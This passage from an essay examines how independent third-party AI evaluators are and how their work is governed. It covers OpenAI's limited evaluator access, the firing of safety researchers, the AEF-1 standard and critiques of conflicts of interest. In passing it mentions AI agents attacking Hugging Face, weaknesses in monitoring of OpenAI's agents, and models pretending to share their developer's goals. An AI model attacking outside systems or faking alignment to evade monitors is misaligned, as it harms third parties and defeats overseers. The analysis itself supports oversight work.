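The evaluators themselves have made similar complaints. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, objected that OpenAI treated Apollo's assignment as covering "one part of one model's training," according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo had already said the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Nightingale's researchers warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result.

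OpenAI answered that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, which it chose because they matter to particular safety claims.

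These answers give reasons to start with a limited program, but they don't show that OpenAI has kept Altman's promise. An employee who needed permission to talk to most colleagues and couldn't read their messages would not have ordinary employee access. Mowshowitz also thinks OpenAI has fallen short of the pledge, but he considers it plausible that the program satisfies the weaker commitments in the White House Accord. He gives OpenAI credit for choosing good evaluators when nobody was forcing it to.

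OpenAI has some legitimate reasons to restrict access. Slack messages could include trade secrets and private information about employees, and Goodfire has received an investment from Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor. But these concerns vary by evaluator, so OpenAI could, for example, let METR search the messages of the teams it is assessing without giving Goodfire the same right.

The limits also give OpenAI a kind of influence that Meta had over fact-checkers. Meta let its partners decide the verdicts but kept politicians' speech out of the program. OpenAI may likewise let METR judge freely what it sees, but OpenAI chose the training run. Anthropic used the same power during METR's assessment by dropping a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and improving its models' abilities. METR had not yet reached a conclusion about this, so Anthropic was not suppressing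 a finding.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

On October 1, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers over allegations that they had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that one of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the Hugging Face incident. Another, Mikita Balesni, had also worked on OpenAI's investigation of the incident. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager on the safety team.

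Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally but not in writing, that it had fired him because of how he communicated with METR. He replied publicly that talking to METR had been his job. Wang said OpenAI fired her on the accusation that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her this access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. In a joint letter on October 8, the three denied any wrongdoing in their communication with METR and any leak to *The Information* of concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model.

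OpenAI says a thorough investigation found that the researchers it fired had violated clear policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company told *Fortune* it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not disclose the specific violations or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. It also denied firing the researchers for raising safety concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

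These accounts don't show whether anyone gave METR information that OpenAI had not authorized them to share. Korbak's role makes it plausible that the dispute involved METR, but his description of a private conversation can't prove it. OpenAI may have had good reasons that it could not publish without violating the researchers' privacy, though it could have given Korbak a written explanation.

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to limit what auditors could see. OpenAI kept working with METR, which was among the evaluators it chose in November. It did restrict conversations between employees and at least one evaluator, but it might have done so even without the dismissal.

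Even justified dismissals could make other employees afraid to speak to evaluators if they don't know which rule their colleagues broke. OpenAI's approved list may help, since employees on it at least know they are allowed to talk to evaluators, but it doesn't help an employee who has noticed a problem and isn't on the list. OpenAI could give every employee a written rule on what they may tell an embedded evaluator, and promise not to punish anyone who follows it.

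### Access as a form of dependence

METR says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and free tokens. Any of them could refuse it access in the future. METR acknowledged in its November assessment that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access.

Suppose an evaluator hopes to do five more assessments at a company, and thinks that one harsh sentence in its current report would reduce its chance of doing them from 90% to 80%. By including the sentence, it would lose half an assessment on average (5 × 0.1). If the sentence concerns a minor problem, an evaluator that cares only about public safety might cut it, because the future assessments could uncover something worse. So the need for access can make an evaluator cautious even if it takes no money and has only good motives. Each omission might be sensible on its own, but the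 reports would be consistently too favorable to the company.

AI companies also depend on their evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly promised outside scrutiny, and dropping METR just after a critical report would make that promise look worthless. METR may therefore be able to publish criticism that a little-known evaluator could not. A company with several evaluators might also find it easier to drop one quietly.

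The clearest evidence of caution would be a company ending or narrowing an evaluator's access after criticism, followed by milder reports from that evaluator or its peers. If an evaluator repeatedly softened its draft conclusions after the company read them, without learning new facts, that would suggest it was protecting the relationship. Researchers could also compare reports from evaluators that want future access with reports on the same question from people who don't need it, such as former evaluators allowed to see the same records.

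Some evidence is encouraging. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that its models posed very little risk from automating research, and concluded that the evidence was inadequate. It also reported that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. METR published both its original review and an updated one that accounted for Anthropic's planned changes, and explained the differences so readers could see how the exchange affected its judgment. Three months later, METR began its eleven weeks inside Anthropic.

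Similarly, Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its AI agents during a three-week exercise. OpenAI then reached its preliminary agreement with METR to test the monitoring again. During its pilot, when it had the most reason to keep quiet, Apollo also complained publicly about its access.

However, METR agreed with Anthropic's most important conclusion both times. In May it criticized Anthropic's reasoning but accepted, based on other evidence, that the risk was very low. In November it disputed whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold but accepted that the risk from the July models was low. METR may have been right both times, but these cases don't show what would happen if an evaluator concluded that a company should stop using its best model, which would hurt the company far more than an embarrassing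 review.

The published reports also come only from evaluators that companies agreed to give access. If OpenAI turned away an organization because OpenAI expected harsh criticism, readers would have no report from that organization to compare with the others. Evaluators could let readers know about such refusals by publishing the access requests that companies turned down, including requests for a first assessment.

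Companies could reduce the pressure on evaluators by agreeing to the next assessment before they read the current report. OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a more complete assessment in early 2027 but have not finalized the details. If they signed an agreement for it before Transluce delivered its findings from the six-week pilot, and OpenAI could cancel only for a serious breach such as a leak, Transluce would have less reason to worry that its first report might lose it the next assessment.

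## Who sets the standards for AI evaluators?

No single body decides who counts as an independent AI evaluator. Evaluators have written a standard for themselves, AI companies have published their own criteria, and government institutes have issued guidance on testing. For now, a company can choose an evaluator by any of these standards or by none.

### The evaluators' own association

The closest thing to the IFCN is the AI Evaluator Forum (AEF), an association of organizations that test AI or study how to test it. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) counts twelve members. They include METR; SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone cause a biological disaster; and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group.

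On December 4, 2025, the Forum published *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* (AEF-1). Its first seven authors, as listed in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), include Conrad Stosz of Transluce, Charles Foster of METR and Samira Nedungadi of SecureBio. So evaluators wrote their own rules, as fact-checkers had in 2016. The evaluators know from experience how a company can interfere with a test, but they also had a reason to write rules that their own organizations could already meet.

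### What does AEF-1 require?

The IFCN certifies whole organizations, but AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time, so METR could meet it in one report and fall short in the next. AEF-1 is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist for the evaluator to fill in.

The basic rule on control, which Bak-Coleman quotes, is that "the system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator." The system provider is the company whose model is being evaluated. The rule clearly excludes that company's subsidiaries. It is less clear whether it excludes an evaluator that gets 80% of its revenue from the company but isn't owned by it, because the rule sets no threshold for how much money amounts to control.

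AEF-1 allows the company to pay for the assessment. SecureBio, which helped develop the standard, explains how it applies AEF-1 in its *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment*. It asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and takes no money for other assessments. It discloses the funding, or the lack of it, in every public report and never accepts funding that depends on the results. METR, which also helped write AEF-1, goes further than the standard requires by refusing any money from AI companies.

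AEF-1 has a general rule that the evaluator must have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation." It also includes specific questions, such as who owns equity in the evaluator and whether anyone on the evaluation team also works for the company or a direct competitor.

The standard also covers access. SecureBio asks for a version of the model as close as possible to the one customers will get, and for another without safety filters or safety training. The second version shows what the model could do if someone got around its safeguards. If SecureBio thinks its access was insufficient, it says so in its report. Readers then know not to treat a limited test as a thorough one, though the company still doesn't have to provide better access.

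SecureBio chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and writing of its public reports. The company whose model is being evaluated sees a report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but has no authority to remove an unfavorable finding. SecureBio itself withholds some material because a detailed account of how a model helped with a dangerous experiment could also help a criminal. When it redacts something, it states whether the redaction materially affects the conclusions.

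Some of SecureBio's practices go beyond AEF-1. It keeps a set of tasks that it shares with nobody, for the same reason that Epoch set aside some of the FrontierMath problems. SecureBio also publishes corrections, which is one of the five commitments in the fact-checkers' code.

### How METR applied AEF-1 at Anthropic

In its November 2026 assessment at Anthropic, METR answered "No" to the checklist question about whether anyone on the team also worked for Anthropic or a direct competitor, according to Bak-Coleman. The answer was accurate, but it would have misled anyone who read nothing else, because one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic. The question didn't cover job talks, but METR disclosed them anyway.

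A checklist also can't make up for missing evidence. An evaluator could fill in every line honestly and still leave the public with little to examine after redactions as heavy as Anthropic's.

### The open letter on embedded evaluators

In September 2026, the leaders of several AI companies called for evaluators to work inside their companies. The AI Evaluator Forum responded on September 18 with an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which set five conditions for this work. These conditions are more demanding than AEF-1 in several ways.

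The letter's first condition is independence. AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators they embed, pay them according to what they find, or have "other significant commercial business with them." Accenture would have trouble meeting the last requirement as Anthropic's evaluator, because the two companies do so much other business together.

Under the second condition, companies should embed several evaluators with different expertise and let them explain publicly where they disagree. This would help readers most when the evidence is confidential, because a disagreement between two evaluators who have seen it would show how uncertain the conclusion is.

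The third condition is transparency. Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and be able to speak to the company's board without going through its managers. Companies may redact a report only for a limited time and for a few reasons, such as intellectual property, privacy and security. Anthropic had a broader right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, though METR had begun that study a month before the letter came out.

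The last two conditions are protection from retaliation and better access. Companies should not sue evaluators over unflattering conclusions, and evaluators should be confident that they will keep their funding after a harsh report. Evaluators should also have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff.

More than 100 people signed the letter at first, and Transluce now counts more than 200. They include Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, Joy Buolamwini, known for her work on bias in AI, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist. The range of signatories suggests that people who disagree about which AI risks matter most can still agree on what makes an evaluator independent. But everyone signed in a personal capacity, so the letter doesn't commit their organizations.

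Jacob Steinhardt, Transluce's chief executive, signed the letter. Two months later, Transluce agreed to its pilot at OpenAI on terms that fall short of the letter's minimum. Transluce may still have been right to accept them, because a limited pilot can lead to a better one, and it told the public about the limits. But OpenAI found four respected evaluators without meeting the Forum's conditions, so it had little reason to offer more.

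An association could give evaluators more bargaining power. The European fact-checkers' network, the EFCSN, negotiates with platforms on behalf of its members, and the Forum could try to negotiate with AI companies over access. That would work only if members were willing to turn down a bad offer and companies couldn't easily hire evaluators outside the Forum.

### Bak-Coleman's criticisms of AEF-1

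In late November 2026, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman questioned the independence of the Forum's members because of their ties to donors and AI companies. Some people involved in the Forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1. On December 3, he published a critique of that document too. He complained that nearly all of its 39 references were about AI and that it ignored the large literature on conflicts of interest in other fields. Medical journal editors have a policy on the subject that is about a page long.

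Bak-Coleman first objects that AEF-1 covers only jobs team members hold during the evaluation. An evaluator who left the company being evaluated last month, or who has an offer from it, can truthfully answer "No." By contrast, the scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. METR's May 2026 Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI among other companies, credited someone who had recently left OpenAI, but its checklist didn't mention this. A coauthor of Transluce's report on how models handle mental health had previously consulted for OpenAI, whose GPT-4o was among the models tested.

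He is right about the question. AEF-1's general rule on potential conflicts could cover a recent job or a pending offer, but it lets the evaluator decide what is relevant. METR's own conflict policy gives a better test, which is whether a reasonable person outside METR would have materially less trust in an assessment after reading the full details of a conflict. A job offer from the company under evaluation would surely fail that test. The Forum could fix most of this problem by asking whether anyone on the team had worked for, advised or discussed a job with an AI company in the previous four years. Many evaluators would have to answer yes, because few people have the necessary skills, but that need not disqualify them.

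He is also right that the text of AEF-1 doesn't stop a competitor from controlling an evaluator. The open letter partly closes this gap by saying that no frontier AI company should own or govern an embedded evaluator. It would still allow a small investment like the one Anthropic made in Goodfire.

Family ties are harder to write rules about. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, and whose father has invested in it. He argues that no specific question in the checklist would reveal either fact. AEF-1 does address equity held by a spouse, and requiring evaluators to investigate every relative's finances would be excessive. But giving shares to a sister shortly before an evaluation is an obvious way around a rule, so a question about recent transfers would be worthwhile.

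Another objection, probably his most important, is that AEF-1 can't address an evaluator's hope of future access. A better checklist wouldn't solve this problem. Nearly every evaluator wants to return, so nearly every report would include the same disclosure, which would tell readers very little. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe AI models risk losing access or facing legal threats. Some scholars have therefore called for a safe harbor, which would legally protect people who test models in good faith.

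The remedy has to bind the company, since the company controls access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends including a safe harbor in the contract between evaluator and developer. It also suggests rotating evaluators so they don't become too familiar with the company. If rotation follows a fixed schedule, evaluators also can't lose a renewal by writing a harsh report, because they have to leave anyway. But if companies choose the replacements, evaluators who hope to be chosen elsewhere will still have a reason to avoid harsh reports. Rotation also wastes some of what the first team learned.

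Finally, Bak-Coleman objects that an evaluator's donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, for example, invested early in Anthropic, although his stake is publicly known. A rule covering every donor and every share would be useless, because almost anyone with a retirement fund owns a little of Google. The Forum could limit the rule to large stakes held by donors who provide at least 5% of an evaluator's income, the threshold in the fact-checkers' code.

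The Forum's best defense is that some of its members already do more than AEF-1 requires. SecureBio has a separate policy on conflicts of interest, and METR disclosed the job talks that the checklist missed. This defends METR and SecureBio better than it defends AEF-1, because another evaluator could adopt the standard without adopting their policies. However, Bak-Coleman goes too far in calling the evaluations "clearly captured." He found ties that the checklist did not record, but he gives no example of an evaluator softening a finding because of one.

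### Who else is writing standards?

The Frontier Model Forum, which is separate from the AI Evaluator Forum, is an association of AI companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes several uses for outside assessments. In a confirmatory assessment, an outsider checks how the company ran its own tests and whether its conclusions are well supported. In a robustness assessment, the outsider examines the company's safety claims with different methods.

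According to the report, developers may choose when to bring in assessors and how deeply to involve them, based on what they think will be most informative. Developers know a lot about which of their models need attention, but an evaluator who sees only what a developer considers informative could miss whatever the developer has overlooked or would prefer to keep quiet. Abdu and Jacobs point out in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that AI companies help design and market evaluations that governments may then use to regulate them, which gives the companies more power over policy.

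Individual companies have rules too. OpenAI published principles for outside assessments in September 2026 and added protocols for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods in November. Anthropic rules out equity stakes and dependence on the company, and it asks for expertise in how tests can go wrong, for example when a model pretends to share its developer's goals. Anthropic's criteria are stricter than AEF-1 on financial dependence, but Anthropic decides whether an evaluator meets them and can change them at any time.

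On September 30, the evaluator Apollo Research offered an alternative in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Under this proposal, a developer would state its safety claims, and evaluators would try to verify or falsify them, then report publicly. This could create a selection effect like the one in fact-checking if the developer chose only claims it could easily defend.

Government institutes have focused on the quality of the tests. Nine countries and the EU belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which until recently was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its July 2026 guidance covers automated evaluations. The Government of Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes that evaluators disclose enough for readers to judge an evaluation's quality and limits, and for other evaluators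 to repeat it where feasible.

AI evaluation needs both good methods and independence. Neither guarantees the other, since a company's own staff could run a flawless automated test and an evaluator with no ties to the company could run a bad one. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026), an NPR report, describes doubts about both the science and the field's independence.

The most ambitious proposal is *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues. Its four AI Assurance Levels range from a time-limited audit to continuous checks that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. According to RockCyber's summary, the paper recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The third and fourth are not yet feasible.

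| Standard | Who wrote it | Main demand concerning independence |
|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | AI evaluators | No control by the company under evaluation; disclosure of conflicts |
| Frontier Model Forum's report | AI companies | Developers may decide when and how deeply to involve assessors |
| Anthropic's criteria | One AI company | No equity in the company and no dependence on it |
| International network's guidance | Government institutes | Mainly concerns how to run automated tests |
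| AI Assurance Levels | Researchers from many organizations | Deep access to non-public information; cooling-off periods |

Some of these efforts involve the same people. Stosz, AEF-1's first author, and George Balston, a co-author, also worked on *Frontier AI Auditing*. The same small group may write whichever standard is widely adopted. That would make the rules more consistent, but any blind spots the authors share could affect all of them.

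### What could make a standard compulsory?

The fact-checkers' code became much more powerful when Facebook made it a condition of payment. A law or a promise by companies could have a similar effect for AI evaluators.

The companies' pledge in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the weakest of these. OpenAI presented its November agreements as a way of keeping the pledge, but each company can decide for itself what counts as independence. The Accord would do more to support AEF-1 if the signatories agreed to use only evaluators that met it.

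Companies can follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code asks them to have qualified, independent outsiders test models that pose systemic risks, meaning risks serious enough to affect society as a whole. There are exceptions, including one for companies that search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one, so a vague definition of "qualified" could let a company avoid outside testing. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop that the EU's AI Office held on what "qualified" should mean.

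The AI Act also lets the Commission evaluate models itself. The Act mentions access through the interface that customers' software uses, and through other technical means such as source code. Draft rules added model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and every level of access that the company gives its own employees. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, supported this partly because it would make long legal battles over access less likely. Under such rules, an evaluator working for the Commission would have much less reason to worry about upsetting the company, because the company couldn't deny it access in the future.

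In the United States, Illinois has gone furthest. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. From January 1, 2028, the law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage founded after leading policy research at OpenAI, endorsed the bill.

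The Illinois law will guarantee auditors some work, a guarantee fact-checkers have never had. But a developer that commissions its own audit can still replace an auditor it dislikes, much as Enron could have replaced Arthur Andersen. A compliance audit may also fail to show whether a model is dangerous, since a company could follow every procedure it promised and still build a dangerous one.

In November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed national legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading companies. If Congress passed such a law, someone would have to decide which evaluators qualified, and the Forum's standard would be an obvious place to start. But Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the proposal "regulatory capture."

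A badly written legal requirement could also do harm. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that such a system might neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than it protects people. For example, a company could defend itself in court with a lenient auditor's certificate that it would not have had without the law.

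### How does the Forum compare with the IFCN?

The Forum has a standard and a membership, but it lacks most of what the IFCN uses to enforce its code.

| | IFCN | AI Evaluator Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Outside assessor | The IFCN chooses and pays one for each application | None announced; evaluators fill in the checklist themselves |
| Public register | A list of signatories, with their assessments | A list of members, but no known register of evaluations that met AEF-1 |
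| Power to remove | A signatory that fails renewal leaves the list | No announced procedure for a false claim to have met AEF-1 |

AEF-1 is about where the fact-checkers' code was in late 2016, before Facebook's money gave dishonest sites a reason to sign it. If Illinois or the EU accepted AEF-1 as proof of independence, evaluators would have a similar reason to rate themselves generously on its checklist.

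An assessor for AEF-1 would need to see some private documents, but probably not a company's most sensitive secrets. The contract between the evaluator and the company would show who can redact what, and the evaluator's accounts would show who paid. An assessor could also ask team members about their recent jobs. The assessment would cost more than the $350 the IFCN paid its assessors in 2020, because the documents are harder to understand than a website, but much less than eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic.

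A register would be even cheaper. The Forum could publish a list of every evaluation that evaluators say meets AEF-1, with its completed checklist and any later corrections. Readers could then see, for example, whether an evaluator had stopped filling in the checklist when it worked for a particular company.

Removal would be the hardest of the three to get right. Because there would be only twelve members, those voting on a complaint would probably know the evaluator they were judging and might be competing with it for the same donors. An outside body could decide complaints instead. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes one that would accredit and fund evaluators. It objects that AI safety claims now rest on tests by the companies or by vendors they select.

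A clearinghouse could stop companies from rewarding lenient evaluators with more work. But like the IFCN, it would judge organizations it also funded. Two separate bodies could avoid this, with one deciding who is qualified and the other deciding whom to pay.

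## Are AI evaluators already accused of taking sides?

Critics already accuse AI evaluators of taking sides, but they disagree about which side. In September 2026, Curi reported that some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing evaluators too close to the leading AI companies. Other critics object to evaluators' ties to effective altruism, mostly METR's.

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members fear an AI catastrophe, and donors connected to it have paid for much of the research on preventing one.

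An evaluator would tend to understate the risks of AI companies' models if it was too friendly to those companies, and to overstate them if it was too alarmed about AI. Critics often combine the two accusations because the same people and donors come up in both.

In a post on X, Bass (2026) combined them into a single theory. By his unconfirmed figures, the Anthropic shares held by Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, grew in value from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months. Bass argues that METR depends on this money, and that alarming reports help Anthropic by making its models look powerful and encouraging regulation that would favor it. He also says METR is on Anthropic's "payroll," although METR takes no money from AI companies. The larger problem is that no METR report could count against the theory, because a mild one could be called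 a favor to Anthropic and a frightening one advertising.

### Bak-Coleman's map of donors, companies and staff

On November 28, Bak-Coleman published an interactive map of the connections between AI companies, charities linked to effective altruism, and the members of the AI Evaluator Forum. He says that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund the charities, that the charities help create evaluators, and that staff move freely among all three. He acknowledges that the map is incomplete and that he used AI extensively to make it.

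Some of Bak-Coleman's examples are individual careers. Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board, used to be its chief operating officer, and was a founding adviser to Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and was a fellow at a Georgetown research center funded by effective altruists. Hedley also directed the AI program at the charity Longview Philanthropy and co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute. Bak-Coleman makes a few exceptions, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology.

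He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell, and a charity with oil money funded the group inspecting them. Few would call that group independent, however honest its inspectors were. He expects defenders to answer that a particular donor has given away his shares or that an employee has sold hers. He thinks this misses the point, because the public has to trust the whole arrangement and can't investigate every person in it.

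The oil comparison fits the problem of public trust better than it fits the donors' motives. An oil investor who paid for a friendly inspector would be protecting an investment. Donors connected to effective altruism mostly support AI evaluation because they fear AI, and an alarming report could lead to rules that lower the value of their shares. Bak-Coleman's evidence about donors therefore supports the charge that evaluators are too alarmed at least as well as the charge that they are too friendly.

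Readers also can't easily tell from a map which ties matter. Hedley's career alone connects five organizations, which makes ten pairs. A map of a field this small would look tangled even if nobody had softened a report for a friend. Bak-Coleman could fairly answer that outsiders have no way to know which ties are harmless.

### Can METR check Anthropic?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) says plainly that it is not. Gyges was responding to an essay in which Dario Amodei proposed embedding evaluators such as METR in AI companies and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

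Gyges's most serious objection is that METR's staff are too close to the people they would be checking. Some of the evidence is METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works in a shared research center, Constellation, which hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had dated or lived with someone at the company being audited would normally have a conflict of interest. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw by that standard.

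Gyges also links METR to Anthropic through money and family ties. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, is the main funder of nonprofit work on AI, and its primary donors have invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Open Philanthropy funded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, and several prominent METR employees used to hold prominent jobs at Open Philanthropy.

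METR seems to have mostly cut its financial tie to Coefficient. However, Gyges reports that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a program that Coefficient had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research organization. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to end up at METR but admits there is no proof. If the grant is part of the $71 million that METR reported in August, it makes up about 14% of the total, so losing it would hurt METR, but METR could survive.

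Gyges also objects that METR is too small. It has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands. METR has far too few people to watch everything Anthropic does, but financial auditors only examine a sample of transactions, and METR needed the equivalent of only two and a half full-time jobs to estimate how fast Anthropic's models were improving. A team that size can investigate a few important questions, but it would miss much of what a resident supervisor is supposed to notice. METR could hire more people, but many of the best candidates work at AI companies, so hiring them might bring it even closer to those companies. According to Curi, one Anthropic employee had just left to join METR.

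Gyges treats METR's lack of legal authority as the least important problem, but it may be the best argument in the article. Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank can't remove its supervisors. This would be true even if nobody at METR knew anyone at Anthropic. Gyges suggests that Anthropic could at least have signed a contract giving a professional auditor enforceable powers.

The article is less convincing when it accuses Amodei of a malicious lie and METR of complicity for not correcting him. An exaggerated comparison doesn't prove bad intentions, and METR had earlier been modest about its role. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or provided meaningful oversight, and it described its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots. That statement predates Amodei's comparison, so it doesn't correct him, but METR could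 easily publish a new one.

### How do evaluators and their defenders reply?

AI companies and safety officials told Curi that AI research has always been a small, close-knit community, and that people who have worked at frontier companies are well suited to evaluating models. This explains the ties, but a former employee's friendships can still influence an evaluator that needs their expertise.

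A past job can also make someone more critical. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, left OpenAI in 2022 after three years, partly because she thought a neutral outside organization should develop evaluations. She told TIME that she had been one of the company's most openly critical employees. A map of careers would show her former job as a tie to OpenAI regardless of her opinion of the company.

Evaluators also point out that they disclose their conflicts. Gyges drew much of the case against METR from METR's own disclosures, and praises METR for its candor. But disclosing a friendship doesn't remove its influence. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly. The review would be cheap relative to METR's budget. Accountants have long experience with conflicts involving shares, marriages and job offers, but they have no comparable rules for judging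 whether an organization worries too much about AI.

METR's investigation of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face has already attracted attention because one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. That answers part of the concern, but people usually discuss a board seat before they accept it. METR could settle the matter by stating whether the investigator knew during the investigation that Christiano might join the board.

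METR's publications are the best evidence on both charges. The table shows how well some of its 2026 findings about Anthropic fit each one.

| METR's finding | From an evaluator too friendly to Anthropic | From an evaluator too alarmed about AI |
|---|---|---|
| May: Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion about risk | Surprising | Expected |
| May: the risk was very low anyway | Expected | Surprising |
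| November: Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before | Could go either way | Expected |
| November: its July models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold | Surprising | Expected |
| November: the risk of catastrophe from those models was low | Expected | Surprising |

The finding about speed could look good or bad for Anthropic, depending on the audience. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted the finding with Amodei's calls to slow down, which made it embarrassing. But Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and some investors may have been pleased to hear that its models were improving so quickly.

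METR's May review was more clearly unwelcome. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models, and METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the lack of detail in the questions. It concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk.

Neither charge fits the whole table. This is only weak evidence against both, because an evaluator that was too friendly might still publish mild criticism to protect its reputation. Suppose we initially think METR is equally likely to be independent or too friendly. If an independent evaluator would publish such criticism 80% of the time and a friendly one 50% of the time, seeing it raises the chance that METR is independent to only 62% (80 ÷ 130). A finding that Anthropic should stop using its best model would be much stronger evidence. If an independent evaluator would publish that finding 50% of the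 time and a friendly one 5% of the time, seeing it would raise the chance to 91% (50 ÷ 55). These numbers are invented, but they show why the harm a finding does to the company matters more than the number of complaints in a report.

The low-risk findings are better evidence against the charge of alarmism. METR had two chances to call Anthropic's models dangerous, as an organization that wanted to frighten people might have done, and it declined both times. But the findings can't show whether METR neglects more ordinary harms.

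### Would different evaluators help?

According to Curi, the White House favors letting the industry police itself. This is an odd answer to the complaint that evaluators are too close to the companies, because the companies would do the job themselves. Others have proposed evaluators with different backgrounds.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI already use more than one evaluator. This would help most if the evaluators had different outlooks and made different mistakes. Suppose three evaluators each have a 30% chance of missing a problem. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss it only 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If they share the same blind spot, all three will miss it 30% of the time, as often as a single evaluator would.

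In most current arrangements, evaluators differ more in expertise than in outlook. SecureBio knows about biology and METR knows about AI agents, but both belong to the network that Bak-Coleman criticizes. A company could answer the charge that its evaluators are alarmist by adding one who doubts that AI will cause a catastrophe.

Facebook tried something similar when it added conservative fact-checkers, and it didn't save the program. But those fact-checkers worked separately, and each could rate a post without convincing the others. AI evaluators could examine the same evidence together and publish a joint statement of what they agree on. If a skeptic and someone from METR both concluded that a model was dangerous, it would be hard to attribute that conclusion to effective altruism. The company would have to let somebody else choose the skeptic, or critics would suspect that it had picked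 an agreeable one.

**Consultancies and contractors.** Accenture is too large and varied for anyone to portray it as a branch of effective altruism, so hiring it largely answers the complaint that evaluators belong to that movement. But it strengthens the complaint that evaluators are too close to the companies they evaluate, because Anthropic pays Accenture for the evaluation and Accenture uses Anthropic's products on a huge scale.

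Booz Allen, a defense and technology contractor, also evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many evaluations focus on performance and fail to measure things such as how often a model creates software vulnerabilities. Booz Allen would benefit if customers agreed with him, but he has identified a risk that has little to do with catastrophe and that evaluators worried about losing control of AI might neglect. A contractor could rebut the charge that it is too close to AI companies only if they were not important customers, and it would then depend on its other customers.

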